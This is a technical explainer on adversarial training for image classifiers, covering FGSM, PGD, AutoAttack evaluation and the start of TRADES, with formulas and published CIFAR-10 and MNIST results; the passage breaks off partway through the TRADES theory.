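# Adversarial training with PGD and TRADES: why the strength of the training attack matters

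## Adversarial examples and how robustness is measured

Adversarial training is a method for making neural networks resist small, deliberate changes to their inputs. A network that labels a photograph correctly will often mislabel a copy whose pixels someone has changed to mislead it, even when the changes are too small for a person to notice. Christian Szegedy and colleagues described such inputs, called adversarial examples, in 2013. In adversarial training, an attack searches for a harmful change to each training image, and the network learns from the changed images, sometimes alongside the originals.

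If the training attack is weak, the network learns only from weak adversarial examples and may stay easy to fool. The two best-known versions of adversarial training are PGD adversarial training, named after its attack (projected gradient descent), and TRADES, which adds a penalty to the ordinary training objective when predictions change as the image is altered. Comparing them requires some definitions and a way to measure robustness without overestimating it.

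### Classifiers and datasets

An image classifier reads an image $x$ as a list of numbers and computes a score $z_i$, the logit, for each of $K$ classes. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}}$$

The class probabilities are positive and add up to one, and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. Multiplying every logit by ten leaves the prediction unchanged but pushes the top probability towards one, which can be enough to make an attack fail.

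Most experiments in this field use CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, with 10,000 held back for testing. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, spread over 100 classes. The usual networks are ResNets, convolutional networks in which a shortcut adds each block's input to its output so that very deep networks remain trainable. WideResNets are ResNets with more channels per layer. WideResNet-28-10, for example, has 28 layers and ten times the standard width. The first-ranked CIFAR-10 model on the public leaderboard RobustBench is a much larger WideResNet-94-16, according to *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026).

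### The perturbation budget

A threat model defines what the attacker may do. Here the attacker may add a perturbation $\delta$ to the image $x$, as long as the size of $\delta$ stays within a budget $\varepsilon$ and $x+\delta$ is a valid image. An adversarial example is a perturbed image $x+\delta$ that meets these conditions and is misclassified by the model.

Two measures of the size of a perturbation $\delta$ are common. The l-infinity norm, $\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|$, is the largest change to any single value. The l2 norm, $\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$, is the Euclidean length. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) fixed the budgets for both CIFAR datasets at 8/255 in l-infinity and 0.5 in l2.

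An 8-bit image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, which researchers usually rescale to between 0 and 1. A budget of 8/255 therefore lets each value change by up to 8 levels, about 3% of the range. For example, a red value of 100 can end up anywhere from 92 to 108. Attacks also clip their output to the valid range, so a value of 3 can fall no lower than 0.

The l-infinity and l2 budgets allow different changes. A CIFAR image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the l2 budget of 0.5. But that l2 budget allows a single value to change by half its range, which exceeds the l-infinity limit of 8/255.

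Researchers choose the perturbation budget $\varepsilon$ so that an attack should not change an image's true label, and it mostly doesn't. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) tested this on the 2,629 CIFAR-10 test images that a very robust network misclassified under attack. People and GPT-4 were on average 25% less accurate on the attacked versions of these images than on the clean ones. The researchers judged 727 of the attacked images invalid and put average human accuracy on attacked CIFAR-10 at about 90%. So 100% robust accuracy at this budget is probably not a sensible target, since some of the errors are on images whose label a person could not recover either.

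### Cross-entropy and KL divergence

A loss is a number that training drives down and an attack drives up. Cross-entropy, the standard one, compares the model's prediction with the true label $y$:

$$\mathrm{CE}(x,y) = -\log p_y = -z_y + \log \sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j}$$

The loss depends only on the probability the model assigns to the correct class. With natural logarithms, it is about 0.11 when that probability is 90%, 0.69 at 50%, and 2.30 at 10%.

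The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two whole distributions $p$ and $q$ over the classes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_{i=1}^{K} p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions $p$ and $q$ is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise, and swapping them generally changes the value. In adversarial training, $p$ is usually the prediction on the clean image and $q$ the prediction on the perturbed one. If a three-class model predicts (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) on the clean image and (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) on the perturbed one, the KL divergence is about 0.10, regardless of which class is correct.

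The KL divergence formula does not include the true label. Roughly, KL divergence measures how much the perturbation changes the model's prediction, while cross-entropy measures how far the prediction is from the true label. If a model assigns 90% probability to "dog" for an image of a cat, and the perturbation leaves all its output probabilities unchanged, the KL divergence is zero but the cross-entropy to "cat" is large.

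### The best single step

Finding the perturbation within the budget that raises the loss most is a hard optimization problem, the inner maximization. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a cheap approximate answer, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It starts by treating the loss $L$ as a linear function near $x$:

$$L(x+\delta) \approx L(x) + \sum_i g_i \delta_i, \qquad g = \nabla_x L(x)$$

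Here $g_i$ says how fast the loss rises as input value $i$ increases. Only the sum depends on $\delta$. Under an l-infinity limit each $\delta_i$ can take any value between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ regardless of the others, so one can maximize the sum term by term. Where $g_i$ is positive the best choice is $+\varepsilon$, and where it is negative, $-\varepsilon$. This gives

$$\delta = \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g)$$

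and the approximate loss rises by $\varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|$. The whole attack costs one gradient computation. (Under an l2 limit the values share a single budget, and the best step follows the gradient itself: $\delta = \varepsilon\, g / \|g\|_2$.)

The sum may also explain why tiny changes do so much damage. Each input value changes by at most $\varepsilon$, but the gains add up across all the values, so an attacker can combine thousands of small gains in an image with thousands of values. Goodfellow and colleagues used this to explain adversarial examples in general.

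The derivation is exact for a linear model. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression to distinguish 3s from 7s in MNIST, a dataset of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. Its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean images to 99% under FGSM with $\varepsilon = 0.25$. That budget is about eight times 8/255, but MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white, and people can still read the perturbed ones easily. A deeper network misclassified 89.4% of FGSM examples at the same budget.

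*Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out that for deep networks the linear approximation holds only close to $x$. The edge of the budget may be too far away for it to hold. FGSM was also designed to be fast rather than to find the strongest possible example. PGD instead takes many smaller steps, recomputing the gradient after each one and projecting the result back into the budget. PGD-20 takes twenty such steps.

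### Measuring accuracy under attack

FGSM and PGD need the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute this gradient. A black-box attacker can only submit images and read the outputs, or make adversarial examples on a different network and hope they transfer to the target. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) explains that robustness research mostly assumes white-box access because it allows the strongest attacks and so gives the most accurate measurement.

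Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under an attack, and the figure means little unless one names the attack. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network in several ways, always with a budget of 8/255:

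| Attack | Where the attacker computes gradients | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| PGD-7 | A copy trained on clean images only | 86.0% |
| PGD-7 | An independent copy with the same adversarial training | 64.2% |
| FGSM | The network itself | 56.1% |
| PGD-7 | The network itself | 50.0% |
| PGD-20 | The network itself | 45.8% |

All six rows are for the same trained network. Someone who ran only the first transfer attack would have concluded that it was almost invulnerable.

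The true robust accuracy is the share of images that the model classifies correctly under *every* perturbation in the budget. One successful perturbation rules an image out of that share, but a failed attack does not prove that the image belongs in it, because the search may have missed a harmful perturbation. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true value, and adding a better attack to those already run can lower the figure but not raise it.

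Croce and colleagues note that computing the exact robust accuracy is NP-hard even for very small networks. Certification methods instead give a lower bound by proving that no allowed perturbation can succeed on a given image, but this bound is often far below the true value.

A model's measured robustness can be far higher than its true robustness. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) re-tested a defence that had scored 75% on CIFAR-10, and its score fell below 10%. The usual cause is gradient masking, in which gradients no longer lead an attack to adversarial examples that still exist.

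Some checks can catch a bad evaluation without a new attack. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) recommends verifying that multi-step attacks beat single-step ones, that a larger perturbation budget always makes attacks more successful, and that accuracy falls to random guessing when the budget is very large. If any of these checks fails, the most likely explanation is that the attack is not working.

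### AutoAttack

PGD requires the researcher to choose a step size, a number of steps and a loss, and poor choices make a defence look more robust than it is. Croce and Hein (2020) removed these choices in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. Their method, AutoAttack, runs a fixed set of four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four.

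The first is Auto-PGD (APGD) on the cross-entropy loss. Unlike plain PGD, it does not need a hand-tuned step size. It starts with a large step of $2\varepsilon$ and halves it at set checkpoints if fewer than three-quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss so far has stalled. After each halving, it resumes from the best point so far.

The second is APGD with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Cross-entropy has a weakness here: when the model gives the correct class a probability very close to one, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A network can therefore defeat the attack just by having large logits. The DLR loss avoids this:

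$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{r - z_y}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}$$

where $r$ is the highest logit among the wrong classes, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits overall. The numerator is negative while the model is right and turns positive once a wrong class overtakes the correct one. Dividing by another difference of logits cancels their overall scale. AutoAttack uses a targeted variant that aims in turn at each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes, which on CIFAR-10 means all of them.

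The third attack, Fast Adaptive Boundary (FAB), searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's prediction, whereas APGD searches for the highest loss within a fixed budget. The last, Square Attack, is a black-box method. It makes random changes to the input and keeps those that help the attack. It uses only the model's output scores, not its gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

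Croce and Hein ran the ensemble on 49 deterministic models from published defences. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and in 13 cases the drop exceeded ten percentage points. Four of their CIFAR-10 results show what the separate attacks contribute (all figures are percentages, and the budget was 8/255 for the first row and 0.031, a shade less, for the others):

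| Defence | Clean | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, DLR | FAB | Square | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD adversarial training | 87.14 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 | 47.04 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 | 56.43 |
| Atzmon and colleagues, 2019 | 81.30 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 | 43.17 |
| Xiao and colleagues, 2020 | 79.28 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 | 52.4 |

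On the first two networks, the three white-box attacks roughly agree, and the ensemble lowers the reported figures by about three points. The Atzmon network has the large-logit problem, so the cross-entropy attack finds almost no adversarial examples, while the DLR attack halves the accuracy. On the Xiao network, FAB fails completely, and Square Attack causes most of the drop in accuracy.

AutoAttack was still the standard tool on RobustBench in September 2026, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* omits one of its component attacks, FAB, on the grounds that it poses no threat to the models under test. In the 2020 results, however, FAB was the strongest single attack on a few defences, including the Atzmon network.

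An AutoAttack score is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a defence can exploit the fixed set of attacks. In *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026) examined a defence that adds a "dummy" class for every real class and counts a prediction of "dummy cat" as "cat". Standard attacks push images from the true class into its dummy class, so the final answer is still correct. An attack that pushes images away from both classes cut the defence's measured robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 58.61% to 29.52%.

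## Multi-step attacks replace one-step attacks, 2014–2018

Szegedy and colleagues had already trained networks on adversarial examples in 2013, but their optimizer was so slow that they could not experiment much. FGSM removed that obstacle. With an attack that costs one gradient computation, Goodfellow and colleagues could make fresh adversarial examples against the current network throughout training. Their training loss averaged the loss on the clean image and the loss on its FGSM version:

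$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,L\big(\theta,\; x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)),\; y\big)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the network's weights. On MNIST, the error rate under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. The error rate on unmodified digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%. A network trained on images with $\pm\varepsilon$ added at random to each pixel still misclassified 86.2% of FGSM examples.

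The 17.9% error rate is for FGSM, the attack that had also produced the training examples. Over the next three years, it became clear that such a figure is a poor predictor of error under other attacks.

### Label leaking

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, applied adversarial training to ImageNet, a dataset of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They trained Inception v3, a convolutional network from Google, on batches in which half the images were adversarial. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the attack made images easier to classify: the network correctly classified 76.6% of clean images and 88.7% of images that FGSM had perturbed by up to 8 levels out of 255.

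They called this label leaking. FGSM uses the true label to compute its gradient and changes the image in a simple, predictable way. A network trained on enough of these perturbations can learn to infer the label from the perturbation itself. The effect vanished when they switched to a one-step attack that ignores the true label and moves the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability, which supports this explanation. Accuracy was then 77.3% on clean images and 73.4% on perturbed ones.

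This explanation may be incomplete. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) reports label leaking even when the attack had no access to the true labels. It attributes the effect to the shape of the loss after one-step training, when a step in the direction of the gradient at the clean image can lower the loss. This can happen even if the perturbation carries no information about the label.

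Avoiding label leaking did not make the network robust. Kurakin and colleagues took the network trained with least-likely-class steps and attacked it with an iterative version of the same attack, again with a budget of 8. Its accuracy was 3.0%, compared with 1.8% for a network with no adversarial training. Against an iterative version of FGSM, the trained network did slightly worse than the undefended one, at 23.5% compared with 26.4%. Kurakin and colleagues also tried training on iterative examples, found no benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary.

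### A network that weakens its own training attack

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) explained the failure in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*. A sufficiently flexible network can make its loss on one-step adversarial examples very small by becoming robust, so that no perturbation in the budget raises the loss much. It can also do so by bending the loss surface sharply around each image, so that the gradient there is a poor guide to the rest of the budget. In that case, the one-step attack produces harmless perturbations, and the training loss is low even though harmful perturbations still exist. Tramèr and colleagues called this outcome a degenerate global minimum.

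They looked for it in the ImageNet network that Kurakin and colleagues had trained. The one-step attack reached on average 19% of the loss that a strong iterative attack could find on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The gradient had become less useful to the one-step attack. The average cosine similarity between the one-step and multi-step perturbations fell from 0.13 to 0.02, which means their directions were almost unrelated. The gradient had not become small, as its average norm was 0.17 in the adversarially trained network and 0.10 in the ordinary one.

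The error rates of the two networks at a budget of 16/256 fit this account:

| Attack | Ordinary Inception v3 | Adversarially trained Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|
| One least-likely-class step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| The same step, computed on an undefended Inception v4 | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two smaller steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

Perturbations computed on another network caused more errors in the adversarially trained network than perturbations computed on the network itself. A random first step, taken before computing any gradient, also worked better against it than a first step along its own gradient, although the gradient step worked better against a normally trained network.

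Adversarial training had weakened the one-step attack itself. One-step examples made on the adversarially trained network fooled an undefended Inception v4 31.1% of the time, compared with 39.2% for those made on the ordinary Inception v3. If the network had only memorized one kind of perturbation, the examples made on it should have remained as harmful to other networks.

Tramèr and colleagues responded by taking some of the training examples from other, fixed networks, whose gradients the network in training cannot affect. This reduced the worst error rate under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%, but the network remained vulnerable to iterative white-box attacks. They also tried the randomized one-step attack as a training attack on MNIST. The resulting network classified over 90% of those training-style examples correctly and 18.0% of PGD-20 examples. (One-step training came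 back into use from 2020, along with a sudden form of this failure, catastrophic overfitting.)

### The min-max problem

Mądry and colleagues started from the property they wanted the network to have and worked back to the training method. They wrote adversarial training as one optimization problem inside another:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

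The inner maximization is the attack, with the weights $\theta$ held fixed. The outer minimization is the training, which adjusts the weights to minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over the data. Problems of this form have a history in statistics and robust optimization that goes back to Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s.

The formula does not refer to any particular attack. If the worst-case loss on an image is small enough, no perturbation in the budget can cause a misclassification, whatever algorithm produced it. In this framing, FGSM is a crude way to solve the inner problem, and FGSM training inherits its errors.

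### The PGD algorithm

Projected gradient descent is a more careful method for the same inner problem. (Here it climbs the loss, so "ascent" would be the better word, but the name has stuck.) For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set $\varepsilon = 8$ on the 0–255 scale and took 7 steps of size 2. One round of PGD adversarial training on an image $x$ with label $y$ runs as follows:

1. Add to each colour value a random number between −8 and 8. This is the starting point $x^0$.
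2. Compute the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the current perturbed image $x^t$.
3. Raise each value by 2 where the gradient is positive and lower it by 2 where the gradient is negative.
4. Project the result back into the budget. Under the l-infinity norm this means clipping each value to within 8 of the original, and also to the range from 0 to 255.
5. Repeat from line 2 until there have been seven steps.
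6. Update the weights to reduce the cross-entropy between the network's prediction on the final perturbed image and the true label $y$.

Lines 2 to 4 in one formula, with $\alpha$ for the step size and $\Pi$ for the projection:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

A red value that was originally 100 might start at 105. If the gradient is positive for three steps in a row, the first step raises the value to 107, the second raises it to 109, which the projection cuts to 108, and the third leaves it at 108. If the gradient then turns negative, the value drops to 106. FGSM can't change direction like this because it computes the gradient only once.

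Seven steps of 2 can move a pixel value by at most 14 levels. That is enough to reach either edge of the budget from the middle, but not to cross all 16 levels between the edges, so the random start can still affect where the attack ends. Mądry and colleagues used only one start per image in each pass through the data because the next pass would draw a new one anyway. They trained only on the perturbed images, whereas Goodfellow and Kurakin had mixed in clean ones.

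The drawback of multi-step attacks is the extra computation. Each attack step needs a full forward and backward pass through the network, so training with seven attack steps per weight update takes roughly eight times as much computation as usual. *Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018), which describes the first use of PGD adversarial training on ImageNet, used 53 machines with one graphics processor each.

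### Why a weak training attack misleads

Let $\delta_A$ be the perturbation that some attack $A$ finds. Since $\delta_A$ is one of the allowed perturbations,

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_A, y) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

Adversarial training minimizes the left-hand side, which is only a lower bound on the worst-case loss on the right. Unlike minimizing an upper bound, minimizing a lower bound doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss will fall. The training loss can fall because the worst-case loss falls or because the gap between the two widens, and the training curve looks the same either way.

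A one-dimensional example shows how the gap arises. Suppose the loss depends on a single perturbed value $\delta$, with $|\delta| \le 1$:

$$L(\delta) = 0.6 + 0.2\,\delta - 0.3\,\delta^2$$

On the clean input, $\delta = 0$, the loss is 0.600 and its slope is 0.2. Because the slope is positive, FGSM moves to the edge, $\delta = 1$. The loss there is $0.6 + 0.2 - 0.3 = 0.500$, rather than the 0.8 a linear loss would give, because the curve bends downwards. FGSM has therefore lowered the loss, and the model trains on an input that is easier than the clean one.

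PGD with steps of 0.25 recomputes the slope, $0.2 - 0.6\,\delta$, after each move:

| Step | δ | Slope at δ | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.631 |
| 2 | 0.50 | −0.10 | 0.625 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.631 |

The true maximum is 0.633, at $\delta = 1/3$. PGD steps past it and then oscillates between $\delta = 0.25$ and $\delta = 0.50$, where the values are within 0.01 of the maximum. Smaller steps would get closer.

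Suppose a weight update makes the curve bend more sharply, changing the coefficient of $\delta^2$ from −0.3 to −0.4. The loss at the FGSM point falls from 0.500 to 0.400, but the worst-case loss, now at $\delta = 0.25$, falls only from 0.633 to 0.625. Measured by the FGSM training loss, this update is a large improvement, although the input is almost as vulnerable as before. Many such updates, across thousands of input values, produce the degenerate solution that Tramèr and colleagues described.

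The gap is also visible in real networks. *Regularizers for Single-step Adversarial Training* (2020) tracked the average loss on FGSM and PGD examples during training. Under one-step training, the two losses were similar at first but later diverged widely as the loss surface became sharply curved near the data. They stayed close throughout PGD training.

PGD's loss is also only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so PGD training does not guarantee robustness. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, still describes adversarial training as an approximation whose quality depends on the strength of the attack, among other things. PGD training needs the gap between the two losses to stay small while the network adapts to the attack, and whether it does has to be tested empirically.

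### Danskin's theorem

The worst perturbation depends on the weights, so it changes when they do. Even with a perfect attack, it is therefore not obvious that one can treat the perturbation as a constant in the outer problem and update the weights as if the perturbed image were an ordinary training image.

Danskin's theorem, from 1967, says yes under certain conditions. Write $g(\theta,\delta)$ for the loss at $x + \delta$ and $\phi(\theta) = \max_\delta g(\theta,\delta)$ for the worst-case loss. Suppose the set of allowed perturbations is compact (for the l-infinity budget it is), $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$ for every $\delta$, and this gradient is continuous in $\theta$ and $\delta$ together. Then the rate at which $\phi$ changes as the weights move in a direction $h$ is

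$$\phi'(\theta; h) = \max_{\delta \in \Delta^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta)$$

where $\Delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all perturbations that attain the maximum. If there is only one such perturbation $\delta^*$, this simplifies to $\nabla\phi(\theta) = \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta,\delta^*)$. One can then find the worst perturbation, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual, exactly as line 6 of the algorithm does.

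Neural networks do not meet all these conditions, because their loss is not differentiable everywhere. ReLU, the standard activation function, replaces negative numbers with zero, which creates a kink at zero, and max-pooling layers have kinks too. Mądry and colleagues thought this harmless in practice, since the kinks have zero volume and training should never land exactly on one.

A more serious problem is that PGD finds an approximate local maximum, while the theorem needs a global one. Mądry and colleagues argued that the theorem can be applied to a smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The update then reduces the worst-case loss within that region, but a higher maximum elsewhere in the perturbation budget may stay the same or rise. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) concedes that the theorem does not strictly apply,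 because the attack does not solve the inner problem exactly, but adds that the method still gives good robustness.

Another problem arises when perturbations tie for the highest loss. Mądry and colleagues claimed, as a corollary, that a step against the gradient at any maximizer reduces the worst-case loss. They proved that a step along this gradient raises the worst-case loss, and inferred that the opposite step lowers it. The inference is sound when there is one maximizer but can fail when there are two. Suppose two perturbations have losses $1 + \theta_1$ and $1 + \theta_2 - 2\theta_1$, which are equal when both weights are zero. From there, a step against the gradient of the first loss reduces $\theta_1$. Reducing it by 0.1 lowers the first loss to 0.9 but raises the second, and therefore the worst-case loss, to 1.2. Reducing $\theta_2$ by 0.3 at the same time would bring both losses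 to 0.9, but finding this step requires the gradients at both perturbations.

(There is a version of the theorem for convex losses, used in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), in which the gradient at any single maximizer is a valid subgradient even when there are ties. The loss of a deep network is not convex in its weights.)

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also warns that updating a model with the gradient at a worst-case example can increase the robust loss. It describes a 2023 method, Danskin's Descent Direction, which combines the gradients from several adversarial examples of the same input into a better update. Near-ties may well be common, since Mądry and colleagues found many separate maxima with almost the same loss. But each update averages over a batch of images, and random starts lead PGD to different maxima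 in different passes, which perhaps reduces the problem.

The theorem therefore motivates the procedure but does not prove that it works. Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments, and reported that the loss on PGD examples fell steadily throughout training. This is weak evidence unless we also know how close PGD comes to the true maximum loss, because the loss it finds is only a lower bound on that maximum.

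### How close PGD comes to the maximum

Since nobody can compute the true maximum loss for a large network, Mądry and colleagues checked whether PGD would find a higher loss from a different starting point. They took five test images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each image until the loss stopped rising. For each image, the final losses clustered tightly with no extreme outliers, both for ordinary networks and for adversarially trained ones, where the losses were much lower.

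The runs reached different maxima, which were about as far apart as random points in the budget, with angles close to 90 degrees between them. The loss dipped in the middle of a straight line between two maxima but stayed well above the loss at a random point. The landscape therefore seems to have many separate peaks of similar height, and it matters little which one PGD reaches.

This is good evidence, but it covers only ten images, and all the runs used the same algorithm on the same loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that every run could have missed a narrow peak where the loss is much higher.

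### FGSM training and PGD training compared

They also trained a standard ResNet and a version ten times as wide on CIFAR-10 in three ways, and tested all six networks with a budget of 8:

| Network | Training images | Clean | FGSM | PGD-7 | PGD-20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD-7 | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
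| Wide | Clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD-7 | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks classify FGSM examples more accurately than clean images but classify no PGD examples correctly. The higher accuracy on FGSM examples is label leaking again. Someone who tested only with FGSM would have ranked the wide FGSM-trained network far above the PGD-trained one (95.1% against 56.1%). Adding a small random step before FGSM would not have exposed the problem here, because the wide FGSM-trained network still scored 95.0%.

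When the budget $\varepsilon$ is smaller, the loss is often close to linear within it, so FGSM finds nearly the same examples as PGD and is a reasonable training attack. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) also found that one-step training suffered from label leaking and gradient masking at large budgets (16 on ImageNet, and 12 or 16 on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers). For ImageNet, it replaced the single step of 16 with two steps of 8.

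PGD training reduces the wide network's accuracy on clean images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The trained network still classifies fewer than half of the images correctly under attack, so it is hardly secure. Mądry and colleagues called the CIFAR-10 result "still far from satisfactory".

### Network capacity

A robust network has to correctly classify a whole box of images around each training image, so it may need a more complicated decision boundary than a network that only has to get the training images right. Mądry and colleagues tested this on MNIST by starting with a small convolutional network, with two filters in the first layer and four in the second, and repeatedly doubling its size.

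A training attack can be too strong for a network with limited capacity. Small networks trained with PGD learned nothing useful and predicted the same class for every image, even though they could learn to classify clean digits accurately with ordinary training. As capacity grew, PGD training began to work and the loss on adversarial examples kept falling.

On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised clean accuracy by 7.9 percentage points but accuracy under PGD-20 by only 2.1. Kurakin and colleagues had also found that larger adversarially trained networks were more robust, with some exceptions under iterative attacks.

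### The MNIST result

On MNIST, Mądry and colleagues trained with 40 steps of size 0.01 and a budget of 0.3, on pixel values between 0 and 1. The network reached 98.8% on clean digits. Under attack, accuracy depended on how hard they searched:

| PGD steps | Random starts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

This is far better than the CIFAR-10 result, but MNIST is an unusually easy case. Tramèr and colleagues pointed out that over 80% of the pixels in an average digit are exactly black or white, and only 6% lie between 0.2 and 0.8. If every pixel is rounded to black or white before classification, a perturbation of up to 0.3 can change very few of the rounded values. A network with this rounding step but no adversarial training misclassified at most 11.4% of digits under an iterative attack.

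The PGD-trained network had learned something similar. Mądry and colleagues found that only 3 of the 32 filters in its first layer were active, and that each thresholded the brightness of single pixels. Thresholding is of little use for colour photographs, whose pixels take values all over the range, so the MNIST figure is weak evidence of what PGD training can achieve on harder images.

### Is PGD a universal first-order adversary?

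Mądry and colleagues conjectured from the clustered loss values that a first-order attack, which uses only gradients of the loss with respect to the input, should not find significantly better maxima than PGD does. If so, a network trained to withstand PGD should withstand all first-order attacks, which included practically every white-box attack in use in 2017. They called PGD a "universal" first-order adversary.

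Some of their results are consistent with this. On CIFAR-10, PGD with a different loss function, taken from an attack by Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, left accuracy at 46.8%, slightly above the 45.8% under PGD-20. But the MNIST table shows that similar loss values do not guarantee similar accuracy. More steps and restarts of the same algorithm lowered accuracy by almost four points. When an image is close to the decision boundary, a slightly higher loss can make the model misclassify it.

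AutoAttack, a more demanding test, later lowered the reported robust accuracy of a PGD-trained CIFAR-10 network by three points. APGD with the DLR loss, a first-order attack, achieved nearly all of that drop by itself. So some first-order attacks are stronger than plain PGD, but only slightly so on this network. The conjecture has held up rather well as an approximate statement about PGD-trained networks.

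It fails for networks trained in other ways. Changing only APGD's loss, from cross-entropy to DLR, roughly halved the accuracy of the defence by Atzmon and colleagues, even though both versions are first-order attacks. The 100,000 restarts could not have revealed this because they covered only ordinary and PGD-trained networks, with only the cross-entropy loss.

The conjecture also applies only within the chosen budget. Tramèr and colleagues rotated MNIST digits by 20 degrees, and the PGD-trained network misclassified fewer than 5% of them. When they then ran an iterative attack on the rotated digits, its accuracy fell to 65%. When they also flipped five random pixels, its accuracy fell below 50%.

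## TRADES and its loss, 2019

PGD adversarial training minimizes only the loss on perturbed images. This lowers accuracy on clean images, and researchers cannot directly control by how much. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the objective into a term for accuracy on clean images and a term for stability under perturbation, with a weight to balance them. They called the method TRADES, for "TRadeoff-inspired Adversarial DEfense via Surrogate-loss minimization".

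### Natural error and boundary error

The theory behind TRADES covers two classes. The label $Y$ is −1 or +1, the network outputs one score $f(x)$, and the sign of the score is the prediction. The product $f(X)Y$ is then positive when the network is right. The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network gets wrong, which is one minus clean accuracy:

$$R_{\text{nat}} = \Pr[f(X)Y \le 0]$$

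The robust error is the share of inputs for which at least one point $X'$ within the budget $\varepsilon$ gets the wrong label:

$$R_{\text{rob}} = \Pr[\text{some } X' \text{ with } \|X'-X\| \le \varepsilon \text{ has } f(X')Y \le 0]$$

The boundary error is the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly but that lie within $\varepsilon$ of its decision boundary, where the score changes sign. Zhang and colleagues start from the identity

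$$R_{\text{rob}} = R_{\text{nat}} + R_{\text{bdy}}$$

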